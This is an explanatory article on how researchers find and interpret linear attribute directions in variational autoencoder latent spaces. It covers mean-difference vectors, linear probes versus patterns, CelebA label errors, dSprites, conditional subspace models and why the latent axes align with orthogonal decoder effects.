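# Linear semantic directions in the latent space of variational autoencoders: how they are found and what the angles between them mean

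## What is a direction in a variational autoencoder's latent space?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code $z$, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. All possible codes make up the latent space, which has straight lines, lengths and angles because each code is a list of numbers. Moving a code in certain directions changes one recognisable thing in the decoded image, such as whether a face smiles. Researchers look for these directions, name each one after what it changes, and compare them by the angles between them.

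### From an image to a code

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder and a method for training it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The model generates an image $x$ in two steps. It first draws a code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, and then draws the image from a distribution $p(x|z)$, which the decoder computes from the code. Kingma and Welling used a standard normal prior, in which each coordinate of $z$ varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This prior is the same in every direction from the origin, so it has no preferred axes.

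The encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given image. The exact answer (the true posterior) is computationally intractable when the decoder is a neural network, so the encoder provides an approximation, $q(z|x)$. It outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$, and $q(z|x)$ is the Gaussian with those values and no correlation between coordinates, called a diagonal Gaussian. Kingma and Welling described the diagonal form as a simplifying choice, but it later turned out to influence which way the latent axes point.

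An image thus corresponds to a small cloud of codes. Drawing an arrow between two images requires a single point for each, and researchers commonly use the centre of the cloud, the posterior mean $\mu$. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026), a paper on choosing which training examples to keep, represents each face by its posterior mean, which has 512 coordinates, without sampling.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity small, on average over the training images:

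$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over codes drawn from $q(z|x)$, and $-\log p(x|z)$ is large when the decoder gives the true image a low probability. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this term is the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction, up to a scale factor and a constant. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$, weighted by $\beta$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Kingma and Welling's original objective is the case $\beta = 1$ with the sign reversed, which they maximised. It is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. López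 and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, call the first term distortion and the second rate, and the objective trades one off against the other.

To estimate the first term, training draws a code at random from the cloud:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of standard normal random numbers and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Kingma and Welling found that one draw of $\varepsilon$ per image was enough as long as they trained on batches of about a hundred images. Because of the noise, the decoder has to rebuild the image from any code in the cloud, so small moves in latent space tend to produce small changes in the image.

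For a diagonal Gaussian and a standard normal prior, the KL term has an exact formula:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing to the KL term. If it has those values for every image, it carries no information about the images. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.39) \approx 2.3$. Using a coordinate to tell images apart therefore increases the KL term, and it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that increase.

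### What the weight β does

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) added the weight $\beta$ to the objective. Raising $\beta$ above 1 penalizes information in the code more heavily. They reasoned that a model under this penalty would find the most efficient description of the data, and that when images arise from independent factors, such a description would give each factor its own coordinate, which is the strictest form of disentanglement. The heavier penalty also causes the reconstructions to lose fine detail.

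Their evidence on faces was largely visual. They changed one latent coordinate at a time from −3 to 3, a range that covers nearly all of the prior, and looked at the decoded images. In the ordinary VAE with $\beta = 1$, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the expression, the glasses and the apparent gender. With $\beta = 250$, head rotation was separate from these other changes. They used $\beta = 5$ for computer-generated chairs and $\beta = 20$ for computer-generated faces. They had no formula for the right $\beta$ and chose it with a disentanglement score or by eye.

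The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the standard deviation chosen for a Gaussian decoder. Reducing that standard deviation shifts the balance between reconstruction error and the KL term in the same way as reducing $\beta$. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* uses a decoder standard deviation of 0.1, so squared error counts a hundred times as much as it would at a standard deviation of 1. Setting $\beta = 0.01$ with a standard deviation of 1 would give the same balance. Two papers that both report an ordinary VAE may therefore have trained their models with quite different balances.

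The autoencoders inside current text-to-image models are at the far end of this scale. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, established the approach of training an autoencoder first and then a generator that works entirely on its codes. They wanted near-perfect reconstructions and applied only a slight KL penalty. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, put $\beta$ in such models at around one millionth. The codes also differ in shape, keeping the layout of a picture with a height, a width and several channels, between 4 and 32 in the text-to-image models that Santamaria and colleagues examined. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, shrunk eightfold in each dimension and stored in 4 channels, has a code of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.

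In a face model with 128 coordinates and $\beta = 1$, the codes roughly fill the round cloud of the prior. With $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the objective does very little to keep the codes near the prior. A result about the latent space of one kind of model is therefore at best a hypothesis about the other.

### Directions, edits and angles

A direction is a vector $v$ in latent space of which only the orientation matters. It is convenient to divide it by its length, so that it has length 1. An edit adds a multiple of the direction to a code and decodes the result:

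$$z' = z + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. A traversal is a series of edits with increasing $\alpha$. Higgins and colleagues sweep a single coordinate, which is the special case where $v$ lies along an axis.

In a latent space with three coordinates, the vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its direction is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An edit of size $\alpha = 2$ moves the code $z$ = (0.5, −1, 2) to $z'$ = (1.7, 0.6, 2). If $v$ came from smiling faces, the decoded image should show a broader smile, but this has to be checked by experiment.

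In a spatial code, a direction has an entry for every channel at every position. Santamaria and colleagues used a very simple direction, which adds the same constant to one channel at every position. Small constants changed the image's colour but not its content. Larger constants also began to disturb edges and textures, so even a successful edit works only over a limited range.

The usual way to compare two directions $v$ and $w$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

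$$\cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $w$ = (0, 0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, the cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. Moving one unit along $v$ therefore also moves 0.64 units along $w$. The cosine between $v$ and (0.8, −0.6, 0) is 0 because they are at a right angle, and the cosine between $v$ and $-v$ is −1.

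How high a cosine must be to be informative depends on how high it would be by chance. López and Triesch trained twelve VAEs on four collections of faces and found the direction in each latent space along which human ratings of attractiveness rise. After they aligned the twelve spaces, the average cosine between the directions of different models was 0.83. When they shuffled the ratings among faces of the same demographic group, the average was still 0.63, because the aligned spaces share so much structure that even a meaningless direction partly reappears across models. The evidence for a shared attractiveness direction is therefore the amount by which the real ratings exceed this baseline.

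### Word vectors and the two claims

The practice of assigning meanings to latent directions came from work on language. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors a neural language model uses to represent words. They reported that each relation between words tended to have its own characteristic offset, even though the model had not been trained on analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point very close to "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

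Two years later, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) cited this line of work in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* as their inspiration for adding attributes such as eyeglasses to the codes of faces. Images are a harder test of the method than words. A word analogy succeeds if the sum lands nearer to the right word than to its rivals, so small errors don't change the answer, whereas a decoder turns the edited code into a full picture in which every unintended change is visible.

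Ethayarajh (2019) showed in *Rotate King to get Queen* that the same word relations can be modelled as rotations combined with reflections, instead of as shifts. For gender, a single such transformation takes "king" close to "queen" and "man" close to "woman". Solving analogies this way was almost as accurate as solving them by addition, and unrestricted linear transformations did better than either. Addition can therefore work without being the only or best way to represent a relation between word vectors.

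Work on VAEs adopted two claims from this history. The first is that an attribute corresponds to a straight direction, so adding the same vector $v$ to any face's code adds a smile, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens it. The second is that the angle between two directions indicates how the concepts relate, with a cosine near 1 for similar concepts, near 0 for independent ones, and near −1 for opposites. The first claim could hold without the second. Smiling and eyeglasses might each have a good direction while the angle between them reflects only how often the two occur together in a set of celebrity photos.

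The training objective does not directly support the claim that directions or the angles between them have meaning. One of its terms measures how well the model reconstructs pixels, and the other measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Neither term includes attributes or the angles between them. If directions and angles have meaning, it comes from the images, the design of the networks, or the method researchers used to compute the directions.

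### CelebA and dSprites

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from the internet, is one of two datasets that recur in this literature. *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the distribution page from the Hong Kong laboratory MMLAB, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each image, including eyeglasses, smiling and bangs. With these labels, researchers can compute a direction for "smiling" without inspecting the latent space.

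The labels vary a good deal in quality. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. The two disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, 141 for smiling and 512 for high cheekbones, the last no better than chance. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. Even among those 12, the labels that come with the dataset contain many errors: by the annotators' consensus, about 43% of the faces marked as bald were not bald, and about 39% of those marked as bearded had no beard. Random errors within each group would shorten the difference between the two groups' average codes without changing its direction. Errors concentrated on particular kinds of faces also change the direction. Short facial hair, which Wu and colleagues identify as ambiguous, is a likely source of such errors.

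dSprites is artificial. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, generated 737,280 small black-and-white images of a single shape and recorded exactly how they made each one. The documentation lists six factors, but the colour is always white, so five vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Every combination occurs exactly once, which means that no factor is correlated with any other. In CelebA many attributes go together, heavy makeup and lipstick for example. An angle between two directions in a dSprites model therefore cannot come from correlated factors in the data, whereas in a face model it easily can.

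Even in this simple dataset, the first claim has limits. No single straight direction can represent the full range of orientations, because a heart rotated through a full circle returns to its original image, while a code moving along a straight line never returns to its starting point. Shape presents a different problem, since the dataset contains nothing halfway between a square and a heart.

Both datasets are still in use. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (2026) reports numerical disentanglement scores for dSprites, whose true factors are known, and compares traversals visually for CelebA.

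## How is a direction found when images carry labels?

Researchers with labeled images, such as those in CelebA, usually train the VAE on the images alone. They then use the labels either to compare the average codes of images with and without an attribute or to fit a linear classifier to the codes. These two methods can give very different directions from the same codes and labels. Fewer methods use the labels during training, which lets the designer choose in advance where in the latent space an attribute is encoded.

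### Subtracting one average from another

Much later work took its method from Larsen and colleagues. They trained a VAE on CelebA images without the labels. Their model also contained part of a generative adversarial network (GAN): a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. They measured reconstruction error in that network's internal features instead of in pixels. After training, they found a direction for each attribute in four steps:

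1. Encode all the images.
2. Average the codes of the images with the attribute, which gives $m_1$, and the codes of the images without it, which gives $m_0$.
3. Subtract the averages to get the mean-difference vector $v = m_1 - m_0$.
4. Encode a face, add $v$ to its code, and decode the result.

Each code also reflects features other than the attribute, such as the person's identity, the pose and the lighting. Features that vary independently of the attribute have about the same average in both groups, so they largely cancel in the subtraction, but features correlated with the attribute stay in the vector. Larsen and colleagues saw this with moustaches and maleness, and later researchers often balance the labels before averaging the codes.

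Adding the vector for bangs gave each face bangs that matched the colour and texture of its existing hair. The same vector therefore produced different pixel changes in different faces. A straight line in latent space does not have to be a straight line in pixel space, because the decoder is nonlinear.

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, computed each attribute's vector from the 100-coordinate codes of 1,000 randomly chosen faces with the attribute and 1,000 without it. They added $\alpha$ times the smile vector to the code of a non-smiling man, and his smile grew gradually as they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Subtracting the vector from a smiling woman's code removed her smile. Judging by eye from a few faces, they reported that only the shape of the mouth changed.

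Using a sample instead of the whole dataset adds random error to $v$. Suppose each of 100 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 1,000 images per group, the error in $v$ has length about 0.45. The estimated vector then has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true one if the true difference between the groups has length 2, but only about 0.75 if it has length 0.5. An attribute that barely shifts the codes therefore needs a much larger sample before anyone can interpret its angles.

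Labels can also come from an algorithm. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, wanted a direction that would sharpen a VAE's blurry output. The vector from CelebA's "blurry" label reduced blur but also brightened the faces, which White attributed to annotators calling dark photographs blurry more often. He then applied a blur filter to a large set of training images, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted the two averages. The two groups differed only in blur, so the resulting vector sharpened images without brightening them. The method works only for attributes that software can add to a photograph.

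### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the coordinates:

$$s(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

Logistic regression converts $s$ into a probability and finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. Linear regression fits $s$ to the labels, written as 0 and 1, by least squares. A linear support vector machine (SVM) maximizes the margin between the two groups. With all three, a flat boundary separates predicted "yes" from predicted "no", and $w$ is perpendicular to it. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) uses this perpendicular vector as the direction for a face attribute. It scales the vector to length 1 and moves codes either way along it to add or remove the attribute.

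Probes on VAE codes predict many attributes well. Hou and colleagues trained a linear SVM for each of the 40 CelebA attributes and tested them on 20,000 images. The average accuracy was 87.0% for one of their VAEs and 88.7% for another, compared with 79.9% for the same kind of probe trained on features from a pretrained image classifier. These averages overstate how well the probes work, because many of the attributes are rare. Both VAEs reached 98% for baldness, but only about 2% of CelebA faces have that label, so a probe that always predicted "not bald" would also be about 98% accurate. The accuracies of 87% and 91% for smiling are more impressive, because nearly half the faces smile.

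A simple model of the codes shows how the weights relate to the mean-difference vector. Suppose that the codes of images with the attribute follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m_1$, and the codes of images without it a Gaussian with mean $m_0$. Both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies within a group and how the coordinates vary together. The best classifier compares the two densities at $z$. The logarithm of their ratio is

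$$\log \frac{p(z \mid \text{with})}{p(z \mid \text{without})} = (m_1 - m_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + c$$

where $c$ does not depend on $z$. The terms with squares of $z$ cancel because the two groups share $\Sigma$. The best weights are therefore

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$$

The probe direction is the mean-difference vector multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Linear regression gives the same direction, and logistic regression approaches it as the number of images grows. The probe direction matches the mean difference if the codes vary equally in all directions within each group. Otherwise, the inverse covariance usually turns the probe away from the mean difference.

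An example from brain imaging shows how large the turn can be. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, considered two measurement channels, which can stand here for two latent coordinates. The group means are $m_1$ = (1.5, 0) and $m_0$ = (−1.5, 0), and the shared covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

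The mean-difference vector is (3, 0). It lies entirely along the first coordinate, because the second has the same distribution in both groups. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is 0.063, and the best weights are

$$w = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has the same direction as (1, 2). The probe gives twice as much weight to the coordinate that carries no information about the attribute. Its cosine with the mean-difference vector is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, an angle of 63 degrees.

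The second coordinate has a large weight because, within each group, a code whose second coordinate is 1 unit above average has a first coordinate that is on average 2 units lower. Adding twice the second coordinate to the first cancels this part of the variation and makes the attribute easier to detect. Using the weights (1, 2) instead of the first coordinate alone reduces the share of misclassified codes from about 7% to about 1%.

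### Reading an attribute and writing it

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter, and the vector by which a signal appears in the data a pattern. The filter is used to estimate the attribute from a code. Because the pattern describes how codes change when the attribute is present, it is the natural candidate for adding the attribute to a code. They were concerned that neuroscientists were treating filters as patterns, and that in the worst case a surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong brain tissue.

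The same confusion can spoil an edit. In the two-coordinate example, the average code without the attribute is (−1.5, 0). Adding the mean-difference vector moves it to (1.5, 0), the average code with the attribute. Adding 0.6 × (1, 2) instead, a step along the probe direction, raises the probe's score by the same amount but moves the code to (−0.9, 1.2). The second coordinate has nothing to do with the attribute, and its standard deviation is only 0.39, so this edit pushes it three standard deviations from its average. Almost no real image has such a code, and the decoder may produce an artefact or change something unrelated.

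A filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single attribute, Haufe and colleagues showed that the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_z w$, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of all the codes together. In the example, $\Sigma_z$ has 3.27 in its top left corner and otherwise the same entries as $\Sigma$, so

$$\Sigma_z \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 - 0.60 \\ -0.30 + 0.30 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

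which restores the direction of the mean difference.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction on image classifiers. They proposed using patterns as concept directions and showed that, for a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the difference between the group means. To obtain a true direction for comparison, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the SVM weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three controlled datasets. The SVM weights separated the two groups of images better. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. They did not test VAEs, but the argument does not depend on the kind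 of network that produced the codes.

In a VAE, how much the mean-difference and probe directions differ also depends on whether researchers use posterior means or codes sampled from the posterior. Sampling adds noise that averages to zero, so with enough images the mean-difference vector is the same either way, but a probe is more sensitive to this choice. If the sampled codes of all images together match the standard normal prior, their covariance matrix is the identity, and linear regression gives exactly the direction of the mean difference. Posterior means vary less than samples, especially in coordinates that the encoder hardly uses.

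Suppose the posterior means have a variance of 0.9 in one coordinate and 0.05 in another, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the attribute shifts the averages by 0.9 and 0.1. Linear regression divides each shift by the variance. On the posterior means, it gives weights in the ratio 0.9/0.9 to 0.1/0.05, or 1 to 2. On samples with a variance of 1 in both coordinates, the ratio is 9 to 1. The two directions are 57 degrees apart, although they come from the same model, images and labels.

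The direction also depends on the probe's settings. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, and in linear regression a very strong penalty turns the weights towards the mean-difference vector. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier weights changed with the penalty and with the random seed when there was little data. A cosine between two probe directions is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they fitted the probes.

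### Using a direction to score images

A direction can also rank images by an attribute. White scored each code by its dot product $v \cdot z$ with the smile vector, so that codes further along the vector scored higher, and then chose a threshold to turn the score into a classifier. Across the 40 CelebA attributes, the average accuracy was 86% for a VAE and 84% for a GAN. For smiling, it was 87% for the VAE and 68% for the GAN. In the two-coordinate example, this kind of score ignores the second coordinate and has an error rate of 7%, which a probe would reduce to 1%. White's average for the VAE is still close to what Hou and colleagues got from trained SVMs, but the comparison is rough because the VAEs were different.

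Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, used the same dot product, which they called a concept score, to find the parts of an image that matter for an attribute. They trained a VAE with 400 latent coordinates on CelebA and computed mean-difference vectors from 2,000 images per attribute. For a given image, they then calculated how much the score changes with each pixel $p$:

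$$\frac{\partial (v \cdot z)}{\partial p} = \sum_k v_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial p}$$

The derivatives on the right come from the encoder. Pixels with large values form a concept saliency map. The maps for hats highlighted the hat.

The maps also depended on how Brocki and Chung computed the derivatives. Because plain derivatives give noisy maps, they used two modified rules that suppress some of the values passed back through the network. For smiling, one rule highlighted the mouth and chin, and the other the teeth and cheeks. They also pasted squares into 10,000 training images and retrained the VAE. The concept score clearly separated images with a blue or black square from images without one, but the map highlighted only the blue square. A region's absence from the map is therefore weak evidence that the region is irrelevant to the score. A saliency map also cannot show what an edit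 along the same vector would change, because its calculation doesn't use the decoder.

### Choosing the step and scoring the edit

The mean-difference vector has a natural scale. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit moves a code by the distance between the average code without the attribute and the average code with it. Scaling the vector to length 1 removes this distance, so researchers then have to choose the step size another way.

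The prior gives a rough upper limit on step length. White noted that nearly all random codes from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution have a length close to 10, with a standard deviation below 1. A step of length 3 at a right angle to such a code increases its length only to 10.4. A step of length 10 increases it to 14.1, which is outside the range the prior produces, and the decoder has had little or no training on such codes.

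A classifier is a better test of whether an edit works than looking at a few edited faces. In *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018) encoded faces as posterior means, added the mean-difference vector with $\alpha = 1$, decoded the result and checked it with a separate classifier trained on real images. For an ordinary VAE, the classifier detected glasses in only 5% of the faces edited to add them. Removing glasses worked in 65% of cases, adding facial hair in 38% and removing it in 61%.

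The result for glasses is far worse than the edited faces in the papers by Larsen and Hou suggest, though both groups had changed the reconstruction error to get sharper images. Blur alone does not explain the failure, because Klys and colleagues also trained a conditional VAE with the same design of convolutional layers, and the classifier detected the glasses it added in every case. A conditional VAE receives the label as an extra input to the encoder and the decoder. For the ordinary VAE, either the direction was poor or the step was too short.

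A longer step would probably have raised the classifier's accuracy, but Klys and colleagues warn against using accuracy to choose the step. Because the classifier responds only to signs of the attribute, its accuracy can keep rising long after the images have become badly distorted. They therefore fixed the step in advance, at the average position of images with the attribute.

Their second measure, which penalizes bad images, was the squared pixel error between an edited face and a real photograph of the same person with the intended expression. Few datasets contain such pairs, but the Toronto Faces Dataset shows the same people with different expressions. The error between the original and target photographs was 91.2, and the ordinary VAE's edits reduced it to 75.9.

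Testing only the intended attribute does not detect entanglement, so a full evaluation also has to test the attributes that should stay the same. Larsen and colleagues came close to this with models that generate faces from a list of attributes. They used a separately trained network to estimate all the listed attributes from each generated face, then compared the estimates with the requested list. The mean squared error was 27.6 for an ordinary VAE and 22.4 for their combined model. It was 14.2 for real photographs, so about half of the ordinary VAE's error would have occurred even with perfect images.

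The same approach works for edits along a direction. The classifiers for all attributes run on each face before and after the edit, and changes in the attributes not being edited measure the entanglement. The "before" image should be the unedited reconstruction, because the VAE's blur can change a classifier's output without any edit. The classifiers should also take pixels as input, because a probe on the latent code would register success for any step along its weights, including the step to (−0.9, 1.2) in the example above, whatever the decoded image looked like.

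### Placing an attribute during training

The methods described so far look for a direction in a model that has already been trained. If labels are available during training, the designer can instead reserve part of the latent space for the attribute.

Klys and colleagues' Conditional Subspace VAE divides the code into a general part $z$ and a separate two-coordinate part $w_i$ for each labelled attribute $i$. The prior for $w_i$ depends on the label. Images without the attribute should lie close to (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1, and images with it should scatter around (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 1. To keep information about the labels out of $z$, an additional network tries to predict the labels from $z$, while the encoder learns to make this impossible.

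The model learns where to place each image within the region around (3, 3). The labels did not distinguish kinds of glasses, but different points in the plane produced sunglasses and glasses with different rims. The plane for facial hair contained moustaches and beards of varying thickness. One attribute therefore corresponds to a small set of directions. To edit a face, Klys and colleagues keep its $z$ and choose a new point in the plane.

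The classifier recognised the intended attribute far more often than with the ordinary VAE:

| Model | Expressions (Toronto Faces) | Glasses, added or removed (CelebA) | Facial hair, added or removed (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE with mean-difference vector | 19% | 25% | 50% |
| Conditional VAE | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Conditional Subspace VAE | 76% | 99.6% | 98% |

The conditional VAE already shows most of the improvement, so most of it comes from using the labels in training. The subspace adds the variety of styles and a smaller gain in accuracy. It also determines the angles between attributes. Glasses and facial hair have separate coordinates, so their directions are at a right angle even if the two often occur together in the photographs. A cosine of 0 in this model therefore results from the design and is not evidence that the concepts are independent.

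Lin, Yang and colleagues trained a VAE together with a linear probe in *Learning Semantically Meaningful Embeddings Using Linear Constraints*, adding the probe's prediction error to the loss. This requires only that a linear map can predict the attributes from the code. The map's weights, and the angles between them, are learned. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear classifier identified the digit in 79.1% of test images after joint training, compared with 76.5% when they trained the VAE first and the classifier afterwards. For an autoencoder without the variational part, the figures were 70.1% and 39.1%. The ordinary VAE objective alone therefore made the digits nearly as easy to classify linearly as joint training with labels did.

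Lin and colleagues also run the probe backwards to generate an image from a list of attributes. If the probe computes $a = Wz + b$, their formula for the code is

$$z = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top (a - b)$$

The inverse exists only if there are at least as many attribute equations as latent coordinates. With 40 attributes and 100 coordinates, infinitely many codes produce the same attribute values. People commonly take the shortest solution, but this uses the probe's weights to change the code as well as to predict attributes from it. Haufe and colleagues note that the result generally differs from the pattern.

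Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fixed the direction itself. Their model is a small ordinary autoencoder for colours, with three numbers (red, green and blue) as input and a code of four or five coordinates. It has no sampling noise or KL term. Instead, the network scales every code to length 1, so that all codes lie on a sphere. To place red on the first axis, $v$ = (1, 0, 0, 0), they added a penalty for training examples labelled red:

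$$1 - z \cdot v$$

The penalty is 0 when the code points exactly along the axis. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. The positions of all other colours are learned. A second term keeps the codes apart by penalizing the 100th power of the cosine between each pair. A cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 almost nothing, so the term acts only on codes that point in nearly the same direction.

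To test the result, Fraser and Wielopolski removed each code's component along the red axis before decoding. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, while the errors for lime and purple did not change. Across colours, the error grew with the square of the cosine between the colour and red, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 in the model they selected and 0.95 on average over 60 training runs. In this model, the angle between a colour and the red axis therefore predicts how much the colour's reconstruction depends on that axis.

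Anchoring red to the first coordinate did not prevent the model from encoding other colours there. When Fraser and Wielopolski permanently deleted that coordinate by setting its weights to zero, the model therefore lost cyan as well as red. In a second design, they added penalties that pushed all examples off the axis early in training and allowed red examples back onto it later. Deleting the coordinate then removed red and left cyan intact.

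Colours are an easy case because the code has more coordinates than the input and a few numbers describe every concept exactly. With two or more anchors, the designer also has to choose the angle between them. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plain-language summary by the method's developers, lists using many anchors at once as an open problem. The developers want to measure at what point adding anchors starts to harm the model's performance on its main task, using pairs of concepts with different degrees of initial similarity.

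## Can directions be found without labels?

Without labels, researchers take candidate directions from the model or its codes, then name each one by looking at how images change when their codes are moved along it. The simplest candidates are the latent coordinates. In many VAEs these are meaningful, even though the isotropic Gaussian prior stays the same when the axes are rotated. The main cause appears to be the diagonal covariance of the approximate posterior, which Kingma and Welling chose for simplicity.

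### Moving one coordinate at a time

The simplest method, which Higgins and colleagues used on faces, is to vary a single coordinate and look at the decoded images. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) starts each sweep from the code of a seed image and shows the results as a row of images. It puts the rows for coordinates with the highest average KL divergence first, because these coordinates carry the most information. For images of a shape that varied in position, an ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, while a model with $\beta = 150$ used only two.

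Traversals remain widely used, as *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) notes, but sometimes no coordinate isolates a single factor. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) ranked 130 β-VAEs by a disentanglement score that needs no labels, and even in the top-ranked models, every informative coordinate changed both rotation and lighting. A traversal also starts from a single seed image, so it is weak evidence about what the coordinate does to other images. Producing the row of images requires no labels, but someone still has to recognise what changes along it.

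### Why the axes are not arbitrary

There is good reason to expect the coordinates to be meaningless, because rotating the codes need not change the images. Suppose a face model has one coordinate for head angle, one for skin brightness and one for hair length. Rotating all the codes mixes the three, but a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves that such a rotation changes neither the log-probability of the data nor the ELBO, provided the posterior can rotate along with the codes.

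The choice of latent axes affects the loss when the encoder outputs a diagonal posterior, because a rotated posterior is generally no longer diagonal. For example, a posterior with variances of 0.01 and 0.25 is a narrow ellipse lying along one axis. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 0.13 and their covariance has a magnitude of 0.12. The encoder cannot output this covariance, so it must use a worse approximation, which raises the loss.

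To work out which axes give the lowest loss, Rolínek and colleagues start from the observation that each coordinate in a trained VAE is usually either passive or active. Passive coordinates have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image, and the decoder ignores them. Active coordinates have a small variance, so each one adds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1)$ to the KL term. On dSprites, with ten coordinates, this approximation stayed within 3% of the exact KL term for the last 90.6% of training.

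The next step is to calculate the damage that the sampling noise does to the image. Let $J$ be the decoder Jacobian at the posterior mean. Its column $c_j$ lists how much each pixel changes per unit of coordinate $j$. For small noise, the expected squared change in the image is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j \|c_j\|^2 \sigma_j^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the noise added to the code, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in coordinate $j$. Less noise would give a sharper image but raise the KL term through $-\log \sigma_j^2$. If the KL term is held fixed, so is the product of the standard deviations, and the model can only choose how to divide the noise among the coordinates. The best division gives coordinates with a large effect on the image less noise, until $\|c_j\|\sigma_j$ is the same for all of them. With two coordinates, the remaining damage is $2\|c_1\|\|c_2\|\sigma_1\sigma_2$.

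The damage now depends on the product of the column lengths, which a rotation of the latent space can change. Rotation does not change the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two columns. The product of their lengths is at least this area, and equals it only if the columns are at a right angle. With more coordinates, the same holds for volumes. The axes that minimize the damage are therefore those whose effects on the image are orthogonal.

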